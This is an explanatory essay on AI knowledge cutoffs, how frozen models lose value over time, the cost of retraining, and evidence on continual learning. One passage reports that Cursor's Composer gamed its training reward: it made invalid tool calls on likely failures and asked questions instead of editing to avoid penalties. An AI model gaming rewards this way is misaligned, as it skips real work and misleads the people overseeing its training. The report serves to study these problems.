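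For Grok-4, the average stayed near 1.7 until November 2024, the cutoff its developer gives. But for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but a reader relying on that date would not expect the weaker results over the previous 22 months. Some of that weakness may be due to caution, since the model declined to answer 47 percent of the questions from those months.

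Scores on news questions can drop sharply at the cutoff, while scores on software and guidelines decline gradually. This is probably because most reporting on a news event appears within days, whereas code and citations build up over years.

The same contrast appears within a single model's training data. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, found that models' predictions of *New York Times* articles got worse just when their web data ended, in early 2020. Newspaper articles mostly stay the same after publication, but editors keep revising Wikipedia pages. In the RedPajama training data, versions from before 2023 made up more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text.

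One comparison comes close to an experiment on exposure. The Pile contains three identical copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. When developers trained the Pythia models on a version without the duplicates, the newest data was just as recent, but there was less of it. Old web copies therefore had more weight, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found a related effect by examining which verb tenses a model associates with each year. Two OLMo2 models treated 2022 or an earlier year as the present after the first stage of pretraining, and 2023 or later after a second stage with different data. Counts of years and verb tenses in the training text shifted in the same way.

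Even an accurate cutoff date may not be the one a researcher needs. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two cutoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, five months apart, so a study that compares accuracy before and after the cutoff could get different results depending on which one it uses.

### What a convincing measurement needs

A test of aging needs unchanged items as a baseline. Cipollone and colleagues' baseline was the stable interfaces. A medical test would include recommendations that appear in both the old and new guidelines, and a legal test would include rules the legislature didn't change. If scores on these items also fall, something other than outdated knowledge is responsible.

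Questions from different dates must also be equally difficult, both in general and for AI models in particular. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that three leading models' ratings fell sharply in recent programming contests, and that human contestants seldom see such large drops. One possible reason is that organizers had begun choosing problems that exploit AI models' weaknesses, to make cheating less useful. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models did better overall on competition problems from before their cutoffs. This held consistently for the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results were mixed or reversed for some other competitions, perhaps because difficulty varied from year to year.

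Testing several models with different cutoffs helps to separate these causes. If each model's score drops at its own cutoff, the training data is the likely reason, but if they all drop in the same month, the questions may have changed. In *LLMLagBench*, a dozen models from nine companies have their first drop in February 2023. The paper suggests that such early drops reflect separate phases of training, but it would be odd for nine companies to end a phase in the same month. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in web data that all the companies used, would better explain the shared date.

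The models' cutoffs must also fall on both sides of the questions' dates. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) looked at 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a cutoff late enough that it could have seen the questions, which left no clean model for comparison. The paper found a stable effect of leakage only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where the models that could have seen the questions were similar in ability to those that could not.

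The cleanest design is still that of Lazaridou and colleagues (2021), who compared an older model with an up-to-date one on the same articles. Most later studies test finished products instead, probably because training a second large model just for comparison is expensive.

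## How often does a frozen model need to be replaced?

Replacing a model costs money, but so does keeping an outdated one. The best time to replace it therefore depends on how quickly it loses value. This varies between subjects, and even between models trained on the same data.

### How older predictive models aged

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) published *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, an early systematic study of what they called AI "aging". Their models were small statistical predictors, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model's performance can decline in many different ways.

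The researchers used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, patients' waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in the city of Basel. On each, they tried a linear formula, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. They simulated 20,000 releases, each time training a model on the year of data before a random release date and testing it on data from a random later date. They scored each model by dividing its squared error on the later data by its squared error at release, so a score of 2 means the squared error had doubled.

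Models got worse with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network predicted Basel's weather accurately for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear formula stayed accurate on the same data for several years. A third group became less predictable as the gap between their better and worse results grew, which an operator who watched only the typical error could miss.

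Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. These swings were larger when the neural network had trained on three months of weather instead of a full year.

The 91 percent figure is the share of combinations that got worse, and it doesn't measure how much worse they got. The researchers also left out datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly from the start, so the figure doesn't apply to deployed systems in general.

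Vela and colleagues conclude that the causes of aging lie in the models more than in the data. The weather example shows that the choice of model matters, but their score can't distinguish an aging model from a harder task. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle raise this problem about measures of decline in general in *Tracking Adaptation Time*. For example, if a stock price doubles and a model's predictions stay equally accurate in percentage terms, its squared error in dollars quadruples. Picking random release dates doesn't solve this, because the test data always comes after the training data.

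Retraining may also fix only part of a decline, as Viquez Segura (2023) found when simulating continuous retraining in *Performance estimation methods for diagnosing model quality degradation under covariate shift*.

### Why some models age faster

Some subjects, such as proved theorems and stable software interfaces, hardly change. Even when data does change, the change harms a model only if it affects the relationships the model relies on. In Vela and colleagues' study, the clinic data had a downward trend and serious outliers, yet one model's error stayed nearly flat for years.

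When the world changes slowly, a frozen model gets worse gradually. For example, as new words enter the news or more taxpayers ask about income from apps, the model becomes slightly less suited to its work each month. Replacing it on a regular schedule works well in these cases.

A fixed replacement schedule doesn't work well for sudden changes. A new model installed the month before Vietnam's address reform would have been no better prepared than a much older one, unless its training data covered the coming change. American hospitals faced a similar change in October 2015, when they switched to a new system of diagnostic codes. The operator of a model that depends on such codes or addresses should plan an update for the day of the change, or supply the new information through retrieval.

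People can also adapt to the model itself. Suppose the treasury now uses the tax assistant to review claims, and it approves every home office claim below $1,000. Once people learn this, claims of $999 become common. The assistant's approvals are then much less reliable, even though neither the law nor people's offices have changed. Fraud detectors and spam filters have the same problem, because fraudsters and spammers profit from finding what gets through, and they have plenty of time to look when the model is frozen. Training a replacement on newer data won't help if it has the same weakness.

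Adaptation can be innocent, too. If a clinic publishes its predicted waiting times, patients may avoid the busy hours, which makes the predictions wrong.

### The cheapest interval

If a model declines steadily, a short calculation gives the best time between replacements. Suppose the tax assistant's outdated answers cost its operator money, and each month of the model's age adds a dollars to the monthly loss. A model that is t months old then costs a·t dollars a month more than a fully up-to-date one. Let C be the cost of one replacement and T the number of months between replacements.

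Over one interval, the cost of staleness adds up to

∫₀ᵀ a·t dt = aT²/2

Adding the cost of one replacement and dividing by T gives the average cost per month:

C/T + aT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of a replacement over more months, but it also lets the model get older. The average is lowest where its derivative with respect to T, −C/T² + a/2, equals zero. This gives

T = √(2C/a)

At this interval, replacements and staleness cost the operator equal amounts, for a total of √(2aC) a month. Inventory managers use the same formula as the one for the interval to decide how much stock to order at a time.

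As an invented example, let a be $10,000 and C be $500,000. The best interval is √(2 × 500,000 / 10,000) = 10 months.

| Months between replacements | Replacement cost per month | Average staleness cost per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |

Replacing the model twice as often as ideal, or half as often, raises the total by only 25 percent, so rough estimates of a and C are good enough.

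If a replacement costs only $5,000, the best interval falls to one month and the total to $10,000 a month. At $50 per replacement, the interval is about three days and the total is $1,000 a month. The operator makes far more replacements but spends less on them overall. As C approaches zero, so does the interval, and the series of frozen models turns into continual learning.

C includes more than the price of computing. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) also count the work of collecting and cleaning data, the experts who deploy and maintain the model, and the added risk of putting a new model into use. If testing each new version of the tax assistant costs $50,000, the best interval can't fall below about three months, even if training is free.

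A model with more users is worth replacing more often. Doubling the users roughly doubles the harm from outdated answers, while the cost of training a successor stays about the same. With a hundred times as many users, the best interval between replacements is a tenth as long.

### When the decline isn't steady

If staleness causes no loss, the formula gives an infinite interval, and the operator should keep the old model. If the loss from staleness grows with the square of the model's age, the best interval depends on the cube root of C instead of the square root. After a sudden break, the operator has to weigh the cost of a replacement against the future losses from keeping the old model.

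Regol and colleagues treat the problem more generally. Their total cost is the sum of the costs of errors and of retraining, and the decline can take any shape. They also derive a limit on how many times retraining can pay off. Let H be the number of periods ahead that the operator is planning for. Let α be the cost of one retraining divided by what it would cost to get every prediction in a period wrong, and let L be the largest difference in error rate between two successive versions tested on the same data. The best number of retrainings is then at most

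H − √(α/L)

If this comes to less than one, the operator shouldn't retrain at all. In the invented example, suppose getting every answer wrong for a month would cost $1 million, and each month of age adds one percentage point to the error rate, or $10,000 to the monthly cost. Then α is 0.5 and L is 0.01. Over 12 months the limit is 12 − √50, or about 4.9, so at most four replacements can be worthwhile. This limit is loose, since the simpler formula gives one replacement every ten months.

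Many operators use software that triggers retraining whenever it detects a shift in the data, but a shift can be harmless, as the clinic data showed. Regol and colleagues found that shift-detection methods retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible replacements, and accounts for the uncertainty in those forecasts. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets, two of them synthetic.

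The cost of staleness also depends on what people ask. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) defines it by the errors a model makes on the queries it receives. If the rules on inheritance change but nobody asks the tax assistant about inheritance, retraining it on the new rules does not reduce its errors.

### The delay before release

So far, the calculation assumes that a new model is completely up to date. In practice, developers spend months on training and testing after they stop collecting data. If this lag is D months, each model is already D months old at release and D + T months old when its successor arrives. The average monthly cost becomes

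C/T + aT/2 + aD

The last term doesn't depend on T, so the lag doesn't change the best interval, but it adds a cost that more frequent replacement can't reduce. In the example, a four-month lag adds $40,000 a month. With replacements at $5,000 each, the total rises from $10,000 to $50,000 a month, and four-fifths of it comes from the lag. An operator in that position would gain much more by shortening the lag than by making replacements even cheaper.

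Continual learning therefore needs both a low cost per update and a short delay before each update takes effect.

### Releases in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers now replace their models much more often than every ten months. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists nine main GPT releases, not counting smaller and specialized models, from GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about one every ten weeks. Google has released its cheaper Flash models even more often. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are all dated within 15 weeks of each other, between May and September 2026, though some of the dates may reflect later updates.

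The lag between cutoff and release varies more. In the table below, the cutoff for GPT-5 comes from Temso's *AI Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), and those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). The developers published the other cutoffs, including those in Google's *Gemini models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Where a source gives only a month, the lag is calculated using the middle of that month.

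| Model | Release | Knowledge cutoff | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | September 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 24, 2026 | December 1, 2025 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | January 2025 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | June 2026 | 2.5 |
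| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 (date of model card) | March 2026 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI's lag shrank from about eleven months to four in just over a year. Google's lag is less clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which would make the lag there about 19 months.

A new release doesn't always bring newer knowledge. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, eight Claude models have only four different cutoffs between them. Opus 4.6 has a cutoff of August 2025, while Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share one of January 2026. The cutoff for Opus 5 is May 2026, and Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 share one of June 2026.

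A company may release a model with no newer facts in it because the model is more capable, as Fable 5.2 is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, compared with 32.4 percent for Fable 5.1. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, the scores are 41.3 and 17.9 percent. The pace of releases therefore can't show how much harm stale knowledge does, since developers also replace models because they have learned to build better ones and because their competitors have too.

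### How a series of frozen models keeps up

When models are replaced regularly, the time since the newest model's cutoff grows until the next release, then drops. On August 31, 2026, the newest Fable model's cutoff was about seven and a half months in the past. Fable 5.1 came out the next day, and the gap fell to two and a half months. If each model is released D months after its cutoff and replaced T months later, the newest model is never more than D + T months out of date.

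In the invented example, staleness costs at most $140,000 a month if the operator replaces the model every ten months with a four-month lag. If the operator instead kept the first model for twenty years after its cutoff, the cost would reach $2.4 million a month, assuming it kept growing at the same rate. In reality it would level off at some point, since a model can't do worse than being wrong about everything.

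The series keeps up with the world because learning continues outside the models. Developers collect new text, find out what the last version got wrong, and train the next one. If they stopped, the newest model would become outdated too.

Users may hardly notice when a model is replaced. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. Between May 5 and October 7, 2026, OpenAI released or updated the model behind that name five times. A program that uses the name gets the newer model without any change to its code, although the new model may handle some requests differently.

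When a model name refers to one fixed version, customers have to switch to a new one themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI gave users of several speech-transcription models six months to move to newer ones. C should also include the work of testing and adjusting to a successor, even though the customer pays for it.

Even when a developer releases new models regularly, their training data lacks the last few months, so they still need retrieval for recent events. Some companies, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, update at least some of their models far more often than the large developers do. How much an agent could gain by learning continuously depends on how quickly its estimates improve compared with a frozen model's.

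## Why might a learning agent outcompete a frozen one?

The best-known argument for learning on the job comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to help produce the show. He rated the models about five out of ten at rewriting transcripts and picking clips, and they didn't improve with practice.

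Patel's human editors noticed what the audience liked and what excited him, and they changed how they worked. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, which matters more than their raw intelligence. A frozen model can do some of this within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad until he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself, but the improvement was lost when the next session began.

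Users can only address this by writing better instructions. Patel compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving written notes on the mistakes to the next student, who has also never played. No beginner will play well on the first try, however good the notes become.

A developer could instead train the missing skill into the model. Patel's answer, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), is a story about a dinner. A biologist said that her recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was easy to train for. But Patel points out that a job contains a great many such judgments, often specific to one laboratory or firm, and that building a training program for each would cost more than it was worth. He also sees evidence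 in what developers buy. They pay other companies to build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense if they expected their models to learn such things on the job soon. (It could still make sense for common tools, as he concedes, because it is cheaper to teach those once than at every customer.)

One person's experience mostly stays with that person, but a developer might merge what thousands of copies of a model had learned in different jobs. Patel thinks such an AI could quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

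### A world too big to learn in advance

A more general argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of the field, and his former student Khurram Javed propose the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton says this must be true because the world contains many other agents. Any agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. It does best with an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, and it has to learn again when it moves to another part.

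A learning agent can outcompete a frozen one even if the world never changes. Suppose the tax assistant is too small to handle the whole tax code accurately. It would do best to devote its capacity to farm income in a month when most of its clients are farmers, and to rental income the next month if most are landlords. A frozen assistant that split its capacity between the two would do worse in both months. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) describes agents of this kind as continually adapting to make the best use of limited capacity, rather than converging to a fixed solution.

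The hypothesis doesn't specify how much an agent gains by adapting. It implies that a learner has an advantage over a frozen agent of the same capacity, but a frozen model with a trillion weights may easily beat a learner with a million. A large frozen model can also adapt in context, for example by using a client's earlier questions to interpret the next one.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies the hypothesis to systems in everyday use. It lists four sources of change after deployment, each of which could affect the tax assistant.

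| Source of change | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Taxpayers learn which claims the assistant approves and adjust theirs |
| The environment | The legislature raises a tax rate |
| The goals people set for the agent | The operator decides that avoiding disputes matters more than large refunds |
| New situations | A client has a kind of income that appeared nowhere in the training data |

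Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should never stop learning if the best possible behavior is out of its reach and it gets a reliable signal of how well it is doing. A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't meet the first condition, since it has nothing left to learn. The tax assistant might not meet the second, because the tax authority may not question a return for years and a happy client is poor evidence that the return was correct.

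Their two commercial examples are Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developer takes about two hours to release a model, collect users' reactions and prepare the next update. This training led to 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system updates its estimates as matches succeed or fail, and it brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. These results don't separate the benefit of training on feedback from the benefit of continuing to train, so a model trained once on the same feedback and then frozen might have achieved much of these large gains.

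A simulation in the same paper does compare a learning agent with frozen copies of itself. The agent learns to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there, and the researchers save a copy every 30,000 steps. With an ordinary hinge, the later copies do as well as the agent that keeps learning. With a hinge that gradually rusts, the copies fail because they never learned to push hard enough, while the learning agent continues to do well. The researchers saw the same trend across 30 runs, though they designed the rusting hinge to show this effect.

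### A moving target

A small calculation shows when learning is worthwhile. Suppose the tax assistant has to estimate a figure that drifts, such as the usual rent for a spare room. At each step, a learner gets one noisy observation of the figure and moves its estimate a fraction a of the way toward that observation. The true figure then moves up or down at random. Let q be the variance of each move and r the variance of the noise in each observation.

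A frozen estimate that starts exactly right gets worse as the moves accumulate. The variances of independent moves add, so its expected squared error after t steps is qt.

Let V be the learner's expected squared error. Each update shrinks the old error but lets in some noise, and then the figure moves again:

V_new = (1 − a)²V + a²r + q

The error settles at the level where V_new equals V:

V = (q + a²r) / (1 − (1 − a)²)

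With q = 0.01, r = 1 and a step size a of 0.1, this is (0.01 + 0.01)/0.19, or about 0.105. The frozen estimate's error passes that level after 11 steps. (If the learner also starts out exactly right, it takes the lead after 9.)

If the figure never changes, q is zero and the frozen estimate stays exact. The learner does worse, with an error of about 0.053, because it keeps reacting to noise.

| Learner's step size | Learner's error if the figure drifts | Steps until the frozen estimate is worse | Learner's error if the figure stays still |
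|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.508 | 51 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 11 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 35 | 0.333 |

A step size of 0.1 is close to the best for this rate of drift. A learner whose step size is too large or too small still beats the frozen estimate eventually, but takes three to five times as long.

The frozen estimate does much better if someone regularly replaces it. With an exact new estimate every T steps, the average error is about qT/2, which is lower than the learner's when T is below about 21. But if each new estimate is already 11 steps old when it arrives, its error starts at 0.11, and even replacing it at every step can't beat the learner.

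### What pooling adds

The same example shows what an agent gains from having many copies. If n copies observe the same figure and average their observations, the noise variance falls from r to r/n. With the best step size in each case, the error falls from 0.105 for one copy to 0.037 for ten, 0.016 for a hundred and 0.011 for a thousand. It can't fall below 0.01, because the figure always moves again after the last observation.

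Patel expects diminishing returns too. He thinks the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

The copies also have to be learning about the same thing. Copies at a thousand firms all deal with the same tax law, but each firm keeps its records differently. Javed objects to Cursor's method for this reason. It combines data from many users into each update, so a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want to teach it something else.

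Separate weights for each customer would solve that problem, but they are expensive to run because chips work efficiently when they apply one set of weights to many requests at once. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel puts the ideal number of simultaneous requests at more than 2,400 for DeepSeek V3, a large model. He estimates that one person using a private set of weights might need over a hundred times as much computing per request. Large companies send enough requests to keep the chips efficient. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that these companies could be early customers, because a model that had absorbed a company's code and documents might be worth the expense when one senior engineer costs over $200,000 a year.

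Pooling could also change competition between developers. Patel argues that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. In such a market, a developer that held a model back would lose experience, as Anthropic would have for four months with Mythos, which it used internally from February 2026 but didn't release to the public until June. Customers would also find it harder to leave, since switching to another company's AI would be like replacing an employee who had spent months getting to know the business.

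In December 2025, Patel had predicted that no developer would dominate the market, because rivals would quickly work out and copy any early version of continual learning. Both predictions could come true, because rivals can copy a method more easily than they can copy what a competitor's agents have learned inside its customers' offices.

### Notes, fine-tuning and the next release

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the current course of AI progress doesn't depend on the kind of continual learning Patel describes. He calls it a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so interesting that it distracts researchers, and expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

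Progress since then favors Lambert in one respect, because frozen models have improved quickly without learning on the job, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on the Remote Labor Index. But that index is made up of separate projects, so it doesn't measure what a worker picks up over months at one firm.

Notes could fill that gap. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines an agent that has a context of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. The agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, so the other half fills up in about fifty days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space for notes would last 500 days. Longer documents stay on disk, where the model can look things up. The essay also suggests training models to take better notes by rewarding them for how well a later copy performs with those notes.

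This should work well for anything a person could write down, such as a client's preferred language or the location of a file, but less well for skills. In the comments on the essay, one critic doubts that a model could match the best human chess players only by reading material in its context. The essay's author replies that Claude can already play a newly invented game from its rules and a few examples, and could improve by reading notes on its mistakes. That is far from mastery, but many jobs don't require mastering anything like chess.

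The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that people have barely tried to make frozen models fit particular jobs. Patel had complained that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had made together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do. He also points out how much society invests in human workers. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and a residency, and few companies have spent anything comparable on training a model for one role.

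That money could go toward fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines doing this in layers, first for law, then for one country's law, then for a firm and finally for a department. The commenter thinks this is still rare because general models improve so fast that a specialized one is soon out of date. AI could also do much of the work of fine-tuning, which would weaken Patel's point about the cost of a training program for every small task.

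Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the difference between how people and models learn is one of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and models can do roughly the same through reinforcement learning. But models learn less from each example and are worse at judging their own work.

Notes, fine-tuning and new releases all add what the last version lacked, so none of these replies is an argument for a system that stops learning altogether. Behdin and colleagues also count regular retraining as learning, and object mainly that people, rather than the agent, decide when and how it happens. The dispute is therefore about where to store what the system learns and how quickly it has to learn.

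### How hard is it?

People at leading AI companies have disagreed about how hard continual learning is to achieve. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems." Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

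Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a solution. Patel sets a high standard. He has in mind an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025, he gave even odds of reaching it by 2032. He also expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected the human level to take another five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave even odds by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up the research.

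In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development, and the leading developers still sell models with fixed weights. If Douglas meant learning in the weights, his prediction has a few weeks left to come true. If notes and other stored memories count, it is much easier to defend. Sutton and Javed, who founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, say that the weights must change and that the missing piece is a better algorithm. Sutton hopes to have one within a couple of years.

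### Better knowledge, same goals

These arguments are almost entirely about knowledge and skill. Patel's editors learned what his audience liked, but they were trying to make good episodes all along. In the calculation, the learner changes its estimate at every step, but its goal is always to get as close as possible to the true figure. A goal-frozen agent can therefore be the learner that wins. Copies with the same fixed goal can also pool what they have learned.

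Changing goals, the third source of change that Behdin and colleagues list, are the exception. Behdin and colleagues treat an agent's goals as whatever its reward measures, and designers may alter the reward when regulations or priorities change. Changing goals aren't the main reason for continual learning in any of their three case studies (Cursor Tab, Lyft and robots trained in simulation).

Whether such a change is a problem for a goal-frozen agent depends on its goal. If the tax assistant's goal is to serve its operator within the law, it can simply learn that the operator now prefers caution. An assistant whose goal is to get the largest possible refund will keep pursuing large refunds after the operator has stopped wanting them, however much it learns about tax.

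## Do today's AI agents gain from learning on the job?

Researchers can rent a frozen model and test how well it learns from its context and its own notes. Testing a model whose weights are updated during use usually requires control of the model and many users, so much of the evidence on these updates comes from companies describing their own products.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is a coding agent made by Cursor, whose Tab feature also learns from users' reactions. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release an improved Composer as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

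Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be almost identical to a real one, but a simulated user is much less realistic, so the agent gets little practice with the person who supervises it. Cursor's model gets that practice with customers. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights and tests the new version for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases that version and repeats the process.

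The speed also helps the training. If the loop took weeks, each update would use the behavior of a much older version of the model, which would make it easier to keep reinforcing a habit after it stops helping.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
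| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements in quality are small, though they apply to a great many edits. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates the improvements took, so we can't tell from the figures how quickly such gains add up. As with Cursor Tab, a model trained once on the same feedback and then frozen might have improved as much.

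The training also rewarded unwanted behavior. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back toward editing, and the share of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the share of edits.

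Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch, because real users notice when their work isn't done. Cursor found the problem in the second case, though, by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and a company that watched only the reward could have missed it. A frozen model may have learned similar tricks before release, but users' reactions can't add new ones to its weights.

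Factories often can't store enough old data to retrain a model from scratch, which gives them another reason to update weights. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) reconstruct old training data from the network itself and mix it with the new data. They tested this method at the engineering company Bosch, on models that predict when machines need maintenance, and they report large gains in all their experiments. But these gains come from adding the method to existing continual learning methods, so they don't show how much Bosch would lose by using a frozen model.

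### Scores with and without experience

An agent that does well late in a job may have been just as good at the start. To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same series of tasks. In one run it kept its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other it started each task afresh. The difference between the two scores is the gain, which they divide by the largest gain possible:

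Normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose the tax assistant completes 60 percent of returns correctly without experience and 70 percent with it. It has gained 10 points out of a possible 40, so its normalized gain is 25 percent.

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series, which include fixing bugs in one codebase, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Each series has patterns that an agent can learn only by doing the tasks. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it needs fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the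 agent has learned becomes wrong.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard covers twelve systems, all with frozen weights. These are seven of them:

| Model and method | Normalized gain | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 24.1% | $30.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 24.1% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, with Mem0 (retrieves relevant memories) | 22.4% | $18.34 |
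| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 18.9% | $18.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a notepad | 18.2% | $31.53 |
| GPT-5.4, with ACE (maintains a playbook) | 7.7% | $62.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history in context | 3.6% | $15.23 |

All twelve gained something from experience, but the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to wrong early conclusions even after feedback contradicted them, and concluded that keeping the history works better than using software designed to manage memories. The leaderboard mostly supports this conclusion. GPT-5.4 gained more with Mem0 than with its full history, but its total score was still higher with the full history.

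The models in this test are now at least a generation old. Newer ones may well do better, as they have on other tests of learning.

An agent's score can also rise while it stores little worth reusing. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a November audit, followed an agent that converts database code from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. After seven batches, the agent had 311 memories, and its score for conformity with reference conversions had risen from 0.141 to 0.155. But through the sixth batch, all its memories were examples of what to avoid, and by the end only one was a verified solution.

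Adding tools, skills or specialist agents to a frozen agent can make it worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds them in stages while keeping the model's weights the same. Leading agents sometimes lost the ability to do tasks they had done before the additions. The largest loss on earlier tasks, 34.7 percent, came from adding specialist agents. Having more options probably makes it easier to choose the wrong one.

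### Twelve hours on one task

Short tasks leave little time to learn, so a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours. The tasks range from scientific modeling to large software projects, and took human experts an average of 57 hours each. The agent can test its own work any number of times, and can also submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns scores or comments.

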